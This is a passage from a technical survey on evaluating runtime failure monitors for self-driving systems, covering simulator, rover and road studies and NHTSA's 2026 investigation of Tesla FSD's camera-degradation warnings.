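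Video records only what happened with the original driver at the wheel. Suppose a driver in a dashcam video sees a kangaroo and brakes. In every later frame, the car is slower and farther from the kangaroo than it would have been if driving software had missed it and kept going. A monitor that raises an alarm one second after the driver brakes may seem early enough in the replay, but by then a car that hadn't braked could already have hit the kangaroo.

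The same problem affects any monitor that checks a car's plan. A tester can run planning software on the recording and compare its proposed path with what the sensors show, but the recorded car never follows that path. After a few seconds, the planner is working from a position the car would not have reached by following its plan. The movements of other road users are also fixed, so a pedestrian who stepped back because the original car slowed down will step back even if the planner's output is to accelerate.

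Recordings selected for their hazards, such as CODA's, contain hazards more often than ordinary driving does, which inflates a monitor's precision. A tester can partly correct for this by measuring false alarms on long, unselected recordings and misses on the selected ones. To find out whether an alarm would have prevented a collision, the tester needs a car, real or simulated, that can brake when the alarm sounds.

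## Tests in simulation and on small vehicles

In a closed-loop test, the driving software controls the car, so a bad enough mistake makes the car leave its lane or hit something, and the tester knows exactly when that happens. The tester can count how many failures came after an alarm and measure how early each alarm came.

The tester also no longer has to decide how large an error in a steering angle is acceptable, because it is easy to tell whether the car stayed on the road.

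Many researchers record drives that end in failure and run the monitor on the recordings afterwards, as Gilpin did with her simulated Tempe crash. Because the monitor can't affect a recorded drive, such a test can show that an alarm came early enough, but not how the car would have responded.

### Early monitors for lane keeping

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, worked with networks that had learned to steer by copying a driver. Their monitor, SelfOracle, uses a second network to compress and rebuild each camera image. If $x$ is an image of $W$ by $H$ pixels with $C$ colour channels, and $x'$ is the rebuilt image, the reconstruction error is the average squared difference:

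$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{i,j,c}-x'_{i,j,c}\right)^2$$

SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail, to the errors from normal driving. It uses this curve to set a threshold that errors in normal driving should exceed only as often as the tester will accept, for example once in 1,000 images. Setting the threshold requires no examples of failure. The tests added darkness, rain and snow in the Udacity driving simulator. In 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving.

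SelfOracle examines only the images, so it may miss a badly trained network that drives off the road in sunshine. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) instead used attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network's output. ThirdEye treats an unusual map as a warning. They reported that it predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead, including failures by faulty networks.

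*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares both monitors with two measures of the driving network's uncertainty. The first uses an ensemble, which is several copies of the network trained from different random starting points. The second uses dropout, which runs one network many times on the same image, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. In both cases, the monitor raises an alarm if the resulting steering angles differ too much.

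The test covered 265 failures in extreme weather and lighting, in milder weather, and with faulty networks. These are averages over the three groups and over alarms one, two and three seconds before failure:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Dropout, 32 runs per image | 37% | 92% | 76% |
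| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% |

The F3 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives recall much more weight:

$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

This weighting is why dropout and SelfOracle score almost the same, although 63% of dropout's alarms were false and only 40% of SelfOracle's were. Grewal and colleagues chose it because a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a warning light but less so for a monitor that triggers hard braking.

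Earlier work cited in the study suggests that three seconds' notice is enough to prevent a failure at the simulated car's speed of 30 mph. The larger ensemble's recall was 84% with three seconds' notice, compared with 100% with one second's notice. These results are probably optimistic, because the published table uses the configurations and thresholds that worked best on the same failures. The test also included only one normal simulation for each group.

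### MarMot's altered images

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) presents MarMot, a monitor based on metamorphic testing, which is a way of checking software when the correct output is unknown. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. MarMot doesn't require a second network or access to the inside of the driving network.

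Their most successful change was to mirror the camera image. If the network steers 0.20 to the left for the original image, it should steer 0.20 to the right for the mirrored one. With $s$ as the steering for the original and $s_f$ for the mirrored image, the monitor's score is

$$u=\left|-s-s_f\right|$$

If the network steers only 0.05 to the right for the mirrored image, the score is 0.15. The other four versions of MarMot darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it slightly, and the steering should stay about the same. MarMot combines the scores of ten successive images so that one odd image is less likely to set off an alarm. For the physical tests, the threshold was 10% above the highest score in seven normal laps.

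A network can pass this comparison and still be wrong. If it steers straight ahead for both images despite an obstacle in the middle of the lane, the score is zero. Mirroring also doesn't suit overtaking, which drivers can usually do on only one side.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on simulated drives and on a small rover with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, which followed indoor tracks marked with coloured tape. The rover's network had completed 30 laps of each of two circuits without leaving the track. They then made the rover fail by applying filters such as blur and artificial fog to its camera images, making physical changes such as covering a line or shining a flashlight, and replacing its network with ones they had deliberately trained badly.

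The table shows the share of failures for which each monitor raised an alarm. The rover has a separate number for each of its two circuits.

| Monitor | Simulator: weather or darkness | Simulator: faulty network | Rover: image filters | Rover: physical changes | Rover: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 54% | 43% | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% |
| MarMot, changed contrast | 17% | 88% | 6%, 4% | 22%, 33% | 77%, 77% |
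| SelfOracle | 100% | 79% | 9%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 26% | 22% | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% |
| Dropout, 16 runs per image | 17% | 46% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% |

The mirroring version of MarMot worked best on the rover, while the version that changes the contrast worked best on faulty networks in the simulator. Each raised a false alarm in 20% of the normal simulated cases. A manufacturer would have to choose one version in advance, or run several and accept the false alarms of all of them.

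The ensemble's results are hard to reconcile with those of Grewal and colleagues, because both teams took their simulated drives from the data published with ThirdEye, including the same 30 drives in rain, fog and snow. This ensemble caught 26% of failures in milder weather and 22% of failures by faulty networks, while Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of ten caught 92% and 95%.

Ayerdi and colleagues used a different rule for setting the threshold, which could explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because their ensemble's AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was only 0.42 on faulty networks, worse than guessing. The choice of networks may matter more. Ayerdi and colleagues built the ensemble for each faulty network from ten networks with the same fault, which might agree with one another while all steering badly. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive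 several laps without trouble, so they apparently used working networks to check a faulty one, which is a different test.

### What happens when the alarm must come earlier

The rover's results also depend on how long each failure took to develop. After a filter or physical change, the rover left the track in about five to seven seconds on average. With a faulty network, it stayed on the track for an average of 20 seconds on one circuit and 40 on the other. A single alarm during that time counted as a successful detection, which may help explain MarMot's 100% recall.

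Ayerdi and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring, counting only alarms that came at least a certain time before the rover left the track. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve. For image filters, requiring one or two seconds' notice greatly lowered every monitor's score. For physical changes, the scores fell to zero at about six seconds' notice; many of the disturbances had not yet begun that long before the rover left the track. For faulty networks, MarMot's score hardly changed with up to four seconds' notice, while the scores of SelfOracle and the ensemble fell steadily.

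In the simulator, the weather was bad from the start of each drive, so conditions did not worsen suddenly. Most monitors did about as well when they had to warn four seconds ahead as when no advance warning was required. A test that starts in fog may therefore overstate how much warning a monitor can give when a car drives into a fog bank.

The rover also completed laps with weaker filters, milder physical changes and less faulty networks. Any alarm in these recordings was false. On the first circuit, the mirrored-image monitor raised an alarm in 50% of the harmless recordings with filters, but in only 35% of the recordings with filters in which the rover left the track. The harmless recordings lasted about 20 seconds, so the monitor had more time to raise an alarm in them. Even so, an alarm in this test was a poor indicator of whether the rover was going to fail.

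The monitor did much better at separating harmless faulty networks from those that drove off the track. At the chosen threshold, it raised alarms for 53% of the harmless networks on the first circuit, but every harmless network scored lower than every network that failed. A higher threshold would have removed these false alarms without missing a failure. However, the tester could identify that threshold only after seeing the results, and would need to check it on other networks.

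### EvoEye and a complete driving system

Lane-keeping networks are much simpler than the software a car needs to drive in traffic. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor, *EvoEye*, on the Apollo driving system in the CARLA simulator. EvoEye reads messages from four parts of Apollo, which give the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path, and the control commands. A small neural network combines the last five sets of messages, covering a quarter of a second, into a risk score between 0 and 1.

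Each moment, or frame, counts as positive if a collision follows within three seconds:

$$y_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 0<t_{\text{collision}}-t\le 3\text{ seconds}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In one set of tests, other vehicles cut in on a motorway, and in the other, Apollo crossed a junction while other vehicles turned or crossed its path. Speeds, positions and timings were random. The motorway test set contains 75 drives, of which 25 ended in a collision, and the junction set contains 132, of which 99 ended in one. On the motorway, 3.8% of individual frames were positive, compared with 15.3% at the junction.

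Collisions are far rarer in ordinary driving than in these tests. Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures imply about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States. At an average of 30 mph, a million miles take 120 million seconds, so about one second in 21 million falls within three seconds of a reported crash. Positive frames were therefore roughly 800,000 times as common in the motorway test as in ordinary driving, and three million times as common in the junction test. Counting unreported crashes would narrow the gap, but not nearly enough for precision in these tests to indicate precision on the road.

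Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye with time to collision, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and a monitor that rebuilds Apollo's messages the way SelfOracle rebuilds images. They set each threshold on separate drives, aiming for false alarms in 5% of safe frames. Each cell lists precision (P), recall (R) and F1, which weights the two equally and equals $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Monitor | Motorway | Junction |
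|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0%, 0%, 0% | 51%, 35%, 42% |
| RSS | 0%, 0%, 0% | 41%, 2%, 4% |
| Rebuilding the messages | 6%, 11%, 8% | 33%, 23%, 27% |
| EvoEye | 22%, 49%, 30% | 71%, 65%, 68% |
| EvoEye after further training | 25%, 56%, 34% | 69%, 75%, 72% |

EvoEye clearly did best, but it had been trained on six hours of drives in each kind of traffic, with the same range of speeds and positions as in the test. Time to collision and RSS are general rules that had no such training. A fairer comparison would also include a kind of traffic missing from EvoEye's training data.

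The results look weaker when the tester counts whole drives. EvoEye raised at least one alarm before all 25 motorway collisions, but it also raised one in 42 of the 50 safe drives, for a precision of 37%. Its F1 score was 54%, while a monitor that raised an alarm in every drive would score 50%. At the junction, time to collision had a recall of 100% and a precision of 75%, the same as such a monitor. EvoEye's most useful result came from a stricter threshold at the junction, where it caught 64 of 99 collisions and raised false alarms in only four of 33 safe drives.

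Cheng and colleagues report that EvoEye's first alarm came a median of 4.2 seconds before a collision on the motorway and 2.8 seconds before one at the junction. They labelled a frame positive only if it fell within three seconds of a collision, so at least half of the first alarms on the motorway counted towards the median lead time but came on frames labelled safe. Some of these may have been genuine early warnings and others false alarms that happened to come before a crash.

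These warning times are measured up to the collision, so the lead time is shorter. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, braking takes up about one second of the warning, so EvoEye's 2.8 seconds would leave about 1.8 seconds to act. Time to collision gave a median warning of only 1.1 seconds at the junction, which would leave almost no time to act.

The further training in the last row of the table addresses the shortage of difficult test cases. A program searches for drives on which EvoEye's risk scores were most wrong, changes them slightly, runs the new versions in the simulator and retrains the monitor on the results. With six more hours of simulation for each kind of traffic, EvoEye caught 31% of the dangerous motorway frames it had previously missed, and 48% of those at the junction. After the same amount of randomly chosen driving, it caught 14% on the motorway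 and 39% at the junction. Testers could use the same kind of search to look for a monitor's misses before it is installed in a car.

### Safe driving towards the wrong place

EvoEye's test counts only collisions as failures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are safe to carry out but prevent the car from completing its journey properly. For example, the route planner may skip a required stop, send the car into a restricted area or choose a route that uses too much fuel.

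They inserted these faults into the planner in a simple motorway simulator and ran 108 trips with each monitor. Three monitors checked only immediate driving risks, such as collisions, and detected none of the inserted faults. The car completed 40% to 48% of its trips with these monitors and 44% without a monitor.

This result follows almost directly from the design, because those three monitors had no information about stops, restricted areas or fuel. Still, it shows that a monitor can score well on collisions and have a recall of zero on another kind of failure. Entering a restricted area could also be a safety problem, for example if the area is closed for roadworks.

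Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would make the car unsafe or the trip impossible. It detected 59% of the faults and raised the success rate to 73%. A simpler monitor checked only whether the car was already breaking a rule of the trip. It detected 41% of the faults, but the success rate stayed at 44% because its alarms often came too late to save the trip.

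The response to an alarm also mattered. In all 30 failed trips analysed, the new monitor had already switched to a cautious backup controller before the failure. In 24 of them, the car also failed on immediate driving safety, mostly in dense traffic. In separate trips without inserted faults, the monitor rejected 1% to 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

### When better driving software makes a monitor worse

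Each of these scores is for a monitor paired with particular driving software. Terrosi and colleagues tested what happens when that software continues to learn. They saved a driving network at five stages of training and ran each version with the same emergency-braking monitor on the same 2,400 simulated trips.

The last version drove more safely than the second when neither had a monitor, but with the monitor it crashed more often. The table shows their results in normal traffic and with twice as many vehicles. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

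| Traffic | Driving network | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Last version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Last version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, further training cut the network's crashes without the monitor by 26%, but crashes with the monitor rose by 18%. The monitor still made every version safer, and the last version with the monitor was safer than the first version without it.

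An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the driving software gets into two kinds of danger. One is driving too fast towards a stopped car, and the monitor prevents 90% of the crashes this would cause. The other is turning across the path of a fast motorcycle, and the monitor prevents only 20% of those crashes. Each number below is for the same distance driven.

| Driving software | Dangers from stopped cars | Dangers from motorcycles | Crashes without monitor | Crashes with monitor | Coverage |
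|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 20 | 100 | 24 | 76% |
| Update A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 18 | 55% |
| Update B | 20 | 35 | 55 | 30 | 45% |

With update A, the car learns to stop for most stationary cars. The monitor is as good as before at preventing each kind of crash, but its coverage falls because a larger share of the remaining dangers are the kind it handles badly. The car is still safer overall. With update B, the car also turns more boldly across traffic. It crashes less often than the old version when neither has the monitor, but more often when both do.

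In general, if $h_i$ is the number of dangers of kind $i$ and $c_i$ is the share of them that the monitor prevents, then

$$\text{crashes with monitor}=\sum_i h_i(1-c_i)\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_i h_i c_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Coverage can therefore fall just because the easy dangers are gone. The whole car becomes less safe only if some kind of danger becomes more common or the monitor gets worse at preventing it. Testers can tell these cases apart if they report coverage separately for each kind of danger, but not from a single overall score.

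Reusing an old coverage figure can make an update look much safer than it is. With the monitor, the last version of the driving software averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre across four levels of traffic. Multiplying that version's crash rate without the monitor by the share of crashes that the monitor missed with the second version gives 0.107, which is 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the driving software and monitor together after every change to the software.

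After the driving network is updated, the tester has to let the new version drive, collect its failures and score the monitor on them. Replaying the old version's failures is not enough, because the new version may no longer get into those situations and may get into others. Monitors that use the driving network's outputs, such as MarMot, may also need a new threshold, since an update can change their scores in normal driving.

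Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the problem can occur, not that it is common. Their simulated car crashed every few kilometres at best, far more often than any car on sale, and they studied only one training run. Their test also did not allow the monitor to cause crashes. A mature car might show a smaller effect, or a larger one if most of its remaining failures are unusual.

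### From the simulator to a real car

A simulated camera image lacks some of the dirt, glare and variety of a real one, and simulated drivers behave more regularly than people. Cheng and colleagues reduced the first problem by making Apollo process raw simulated sensor data, whereas many earlier tests gave the driving system a perfect list of nearby objects. Their test therefore includes perception errors, but only errors on simulated images and LiDAR data.

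The rover tests suggest how much results can change outside a simulator. In the simulator, SelfOracle caught every failure caused by weather or darkness, but on the rover it caught only about 10% of those caused by filters or physical changes. On faulty networks, its recall fell from 79% in the simulator to zero on the rover, while recall for MarMot's mirrored-image version rose from 43% to 100%. Anyone choosing a monitor by its simulator results in bad weather would have picked SelfOracle, which was one of the weakest on the rover.

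This was not a controlled comparison, because the driving networks, tracks, disturbances and time available for an alarm all differed. The change therefore can't be attributed to the simulator alone. The rover was also very different from a car on the road, since it drove indoors at less than walking pace, with no traffic.

The rover tests allow a somewhat fairer comparison because the vehicle, tracks and original driving network stayed the same. The ensemble caught about a third of the failures caused by image filters but only two of the 18 caused by physical changes. MarMot's mirrored-image version caught about half of each kind. The evidence is weak because the physical sample is small, but it suggests that artificial image filters can favour some monitors over others even on a real vehicle.

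A tester could measure the gap properly by driving a car along a route, rebuilding that route in a simulator, and running the same driving software and monitor in both. Ordinary driving would be enough to compare false alarm rates. Comparing misses would require failures in the real car too, which a tester could cause on a closed track at low speed or collect from cars already on the road.

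## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Failures on the road are rare and seldom come with reliable labels, so researchers have used disengagements, which are more common, as a stand-in for failure. A disengagement occurs when control passes back to the driver.

### A second network that argues with Autopilot

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested a monitor on the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steered and controlled speed while the driver supervised. They had no access to Autopilot's software, so they trained a second network to steer from camera images. The monitor raised an alarm when this network's steering differed greatly from Autopilot's.

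Their data came from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas and included 6,500 disengagements, or about one every four minutes. The monitor limits both steering angles to 10 degrees either way and rescales them to run from −1 to 1. If $a_k$ is Autopilot's rescaled angle in video frame $k$ and $b_k$ is the second network's, the disagreement over one second (30 frames) is

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{30}\left|a_k-b_k\right|$$

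The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.3 degrees held for the whole second.

The researchers scored the monitor on equal numbers of one-second windows from disengagement periods and from other driving. A disengagement period ran from five seconds before the disengagement to one second after it. The miss rate and the false alarm rate averaged 9.6%, so the monitor classified 90.4% of the windows correctly. The paper's abstract describes the 90.4% as the share of disengagements the monitor predicted, among those that human annotators had labelled as challenging. The method section instead treats every disengagement as challenging and gives the figure as accuracy on the windows.

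Half of those windows came from disengagement periods, but the five seconds before each of 6,500 disengagements add up to only about nine hours, or 2.1% of the driving. If the monitor missed 9.6% of those seconds and raised false alarms in 9.6% of all others, about 17% of the seconds it flagged would be correct. False alarms would take up more than five minutes of every hour of driving.

The windows taken after a disengagement are also a problem because the driver may already be steering, so the monitor could be detecting the takeover instead of predicting it. Results for only the five seconds before the disengagement would be more informative.

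A further weakness is that the second network learned from steering angles recorded while Autopilot was driving. If Autopilot regularly made the same mistake, the network may have learned to make it too, and the two would agree. An image classification test by Fridman and colleagues gives some idea of how often two networks share an error. They compared two well-known classifiers on 50,000 images. The classifiers disagreed on 58% of the images that the main classifier got wrong and gave the same wrong answer on the other 42%.

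The researchers also installed the monitor in a Tesla Model S, where it displayed a warning less than 0.2 seconds after the camera recorded the scene. They report that it seemed to work reliably on an evening rush-hour drive and warned the driver of several difficult situations. They do not report how many failures it missed or how many false alarms it raised, so the drive shows that the monitor can run in a car but not how well it detects failures.

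### Predicting disengagements in BMW's test cars

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Kuhn (2022) trained a monitor directly on disengagements. Test drivers have to supervise prototype cars anyway, so each intervention provides a failure label without extra work. BMW supplied six months of recordings from city streets and motorways around Munich, including drives in snow, rain and fog.

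The recordings contained 2,549 usable disengagements. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each one and added the same number of ten-second sequences chosen at random from uninterrupted driving, for a total of about 14 hours. He used 80% of the data for training, 10% for adjusting the method and 10% for testing, which gave a test set of 255 sequences of each kind.

One version of the monitor used only the car's speed, steering angle, turning rate, and forward and sideways acceleration, measured ten times a second. A network designed for sequences took three seconds of these measurements as input and estimated the probability of a disengagement. Other versions used the car's planned path or its front camera. The camera version used the differences between images taken one second apart, which highlight moving objects.

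The monitor's average accuracy was about 78% using the car's movements, 79.6% using its planned path, 85.1% using camera images and 89.1% using all three. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the combined monitor predicted over 86% of failures, with a false alarm rate just under 15%. An earlier version, described in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), reached more than 85% accuracy, also seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 20%.

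Seven seconds is useful warning, and the true lead time may be longer because a careful test driver takes over before it is too late to act. The false alarm rate is a bigger obstacle, since an alarm that is on for 15% of ordinary driving would sound for nine minutes in every hour.

It is also unclear how much the monitor learned to recognize failures rather than difficult places. Kuhn found that the cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the uninterrupted sequences, and that the version using only the car's movements relied on this difference. That version tended to miss failures at unusually high speeds and to raise false alarms during slow, successful driving. Kuhn and colleagues write that their camera version learned to detect generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections.

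Suppose that 86% of disengagements happened at junctions, where the cars spent 15% of their ordinary driving time. An alarm that came on at every junction would match the combined monitor's results at seven seconds without detecting whether the car was about to fail. A better test would compare each disengagement with successful drives through the same junction in similar traffic. It would also keep all recordings from some junctions out of the training data, because a monitor may otherwise identify places where failures occurred in that data.

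Other researchers can't easily run that comparison. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, an earlier paper from the same project, explains that it used BMW's recordings because no public data on real disengagements existed.

### Why a takeover is an imperfect label

Both studies treat a disengagement as a sign that the automation was failing. Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement prevented a crash, but regards them as the closest substitute available. His data combine manual disengagements with automatic ones, which the car's existing safety checks triggered. Predicting an automatic disengagement may give the driver more time, but the car had already detected that problem. Manual disengagements are more important for a new monitor because, as he points out, the car would have kept driving.

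Drivers also take over when nothing is going wrong. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, found that people intervened before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or unsafe, or did not trust the car. One driver described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic and pressing the accelerator because he was "not willing to find out" how the car would handle it. Nobody knows whether the car would have turned safely, so the takeover doesn't show whether an alarm would have been correct.

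Records of why a takeover happened only partly solve this problem. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) describes software that extracts causes from disengagement reports. Of the 369 distinct causes it categorised, 52 concerned perception and 52 planning, while 41 concerned the test driver and 60 other drivers and vehicles. Because these figures count distinct causes rather than events, they don't show what share of takeovers were unnecessary, but they do show that takeovers have causes other than automation failure. Some of Autopilot's 6,500 disengagements may also have been routine, since a driver who wants to leave the motorway has to take the wheel.

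Drivers also sometimes fail to take over when they should, as happened in the Tempe crash. If a driver doesn't notice a danger and the car happens to get through it, the recording looks like successful driving, and a monitor's alarm would be counted as false. Experiments with people are needed to measure how well drivers notice failures, but even occasional lapses affect the labels.

These errors can reverse the ranking of two monitors. In the following invented example, drivers take control 100 times, with good reason in 60 of those cases, and fail to react to ten other dangers.

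| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms before the 60 necessary takeovers | 50 | 45 |
| Alarms before the 40 unnecessary takeovers | 5 | 38 |
| Alarms before the 10 dangers with no takeover | 8 | 1 |
| Recall scored against takeovers | 55% | 83% |
| Recall for real dangers | 83% | 66% |

A tester who had only takeover data would choose monitor B, which is better at predicting when drivers get nervous, even though monitor A is better at detecting danger.

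Simulating what the car would have done without a takeover could show which takeovers were necessary, though with the same uncertainty as judging a monitor's own interventions in testing. Finding dangers that did not lead to a takeover requires reviewing a sample of apparently uneventful driving.

Companies also use interventions to measure their driving software. In its November 2026 release notes for version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla claimed a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate" (Teslarati, *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*, 2026). Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* notes that Tesla has not explained how it calculated the figure. Version 15 also monitors driver attention less strictly in some driving modes. Drivers who pay less attention may intervene less often even if the car makes just as many mistakes.

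### Tesla's warning for impaired cameras

Some of the dangers missing from takeover records appear in crash reports. NHTSA's investigation of FSD is an unusually detailed public example because the alleged defect is in the monitor. Like Autopilot, FSD requires the driver to supervise. Its "degradation detection system" is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the first stage of the investigation, says Tesla introduced this monitor after it began switching in mid-2021 from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the switch by saying that vision had become so good that adding radar made the combined signal worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him and objects that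 fog and glare have little effect on radar. Without radar, FSD also has no other kind of sensor to check what the cameras detect on the road ahead.

In November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, based on four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The engineering analysis, a stage that often comes just before a recall, covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik, compared with an estimated 2,410,002 in the summary of the preliminary evaluation. The larger group includes cars up to the 2026 model year, as *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports.

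By then, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor either missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

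The crashes therefore involve two problems, detecting impaired cameras and detecting them soon enough for the driver to take over.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The existing monitor had apparently failed in all nine, so an update that helped in three could be a real improvement, although Jalopnik calls the result a failing grade. The estimate is Tesla's own, and it counts crashes that the update might have affected, not necessarily prevented. It also can't show whether the update introduced new misses in other situations.

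The reported number of crashes may be too low. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period. Jalopnik adds that a separate investigation concerns delays in Tesla's crash reports.

Tesla says publicly that FSD copes well with poor visibility. In April 2025, the company said that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Almost a year later, when NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, it still had no information on when Tesla had released this method or which cars had it. Musk has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla has written that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla's website also states, in a footnote, that the driver must actively supervise and that the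 system does not make the car autonomous. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA lists these statements among 15 public claims and asks whether each is accurate.

### The evidence that NHTSA has demanded

The letter contains 24 requests, and several are for measurements needed to test a monitor. NHTSA wants Tesla to list the kinds of poor visibility that the monitor can and cannot recognise. For recognised conditions in which FSD hands over control, Tesla must give the times from an obstruction first coming into view to the monitor detecting it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the handover. Tesla must also state how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare.

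Even a short average delay can leave the driver too little time to react. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres every second. If the monitor takes two seconds to recognise a bank of dust and another second to issue an alert, the car travels over 80 metres before the driver gets a warning.

For each crash, NHTSA asks how many visibility alerts the car issued during the drive, whether they were visual, audible or not shown to the driver, and how long before the crash the last one came. It also asks for the software version, the speed at impact, and any video and vehicle logs. With this information, an investigator could tell whether the monitor failed to detect the problem, detected it without alerting the driver, or issued an alert that the driver didn't act on.

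A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, which may have made the alert harder to notice. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. A test based only on the monitor's internal signal would give the same score before and after such a change.

Other requests concern how Tesla developed two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Tesla must provide the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the alarm threshold. It must also provide the number of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, and ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor.

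NHTSA also asks Tesla about any update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility or the needless braking they caused. For each update, Tesla must report the change in missed detections, which may have risen as false alarms fell.

In the letter, NHTSA also cites an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and requests the related test records and internal messages. The title alone is suggestive but weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers had concluded.

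Tesla's response was due on 12 August 2026, and the company could ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public response, recall or decision to close the case. Meanwhile, FSD has become more widely used. Musk told shareholders that month that it had 1.7 million paying customers (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*, 2026).

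### What crashes can and can't measure

The crashes are strong evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary conditions such as sun glare, and can do so while FSD is failing to detect a vehicle ahead. A monitor is least useful if it tends to fail when the system it checks fails. Nine cases are enough to show such a weakness, and detailed logs may show its cause.

Crash reports are not enough to calculate the monitor's recall. If the monitor warns in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash, so the investigation doesn't count the success. If the monitor missed only the nine cases in NHTSA's files, the same crash reports would be consistent with a recall of 91% (if it gave 91 timely warnings in similar conditions) or 99.9% (if it gave 8,991).

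The nine crashes don't provide a full count of misses, because a monitor can fail to notice impaired cameras on an empty road without the car hitting anything. They also leave out most false alarms, since a needless warning on a clear day rarely causes a crash. The crashes alone therefore can't show whether a more sensitive monitor would warn drivers so often that they began to ignore it.

Tesla's reply to NHTSA could fill part of this gap. NHTSA has asked for the total miles driven each month with FSD, Autopilot and manual control, which it could use to calculate crash rates. It has also asked for counts of misses and false alarms, which it could use to calculate recall and precision. But those counts come from Tesla's own test sets, and if these contain mostly clear examples of fog and glare, recall may be higher on them than on the road.

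A better measurement would select drives by their conditions rather than by crashes or alerts. An investigator could use weather records and the position of the sun to find drives that probably included fog or strong glare. Reviewers who did not know when the monitor had sounded could then watch a random sample of the videos and mark when the cameras became impaired. A similar sample of drives in clear weather would show how often the monitor raised false alarms. Tesla could supply these recordings only if its cars had saved video from uneventful drives as well as from crashes.

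### Rules and standards

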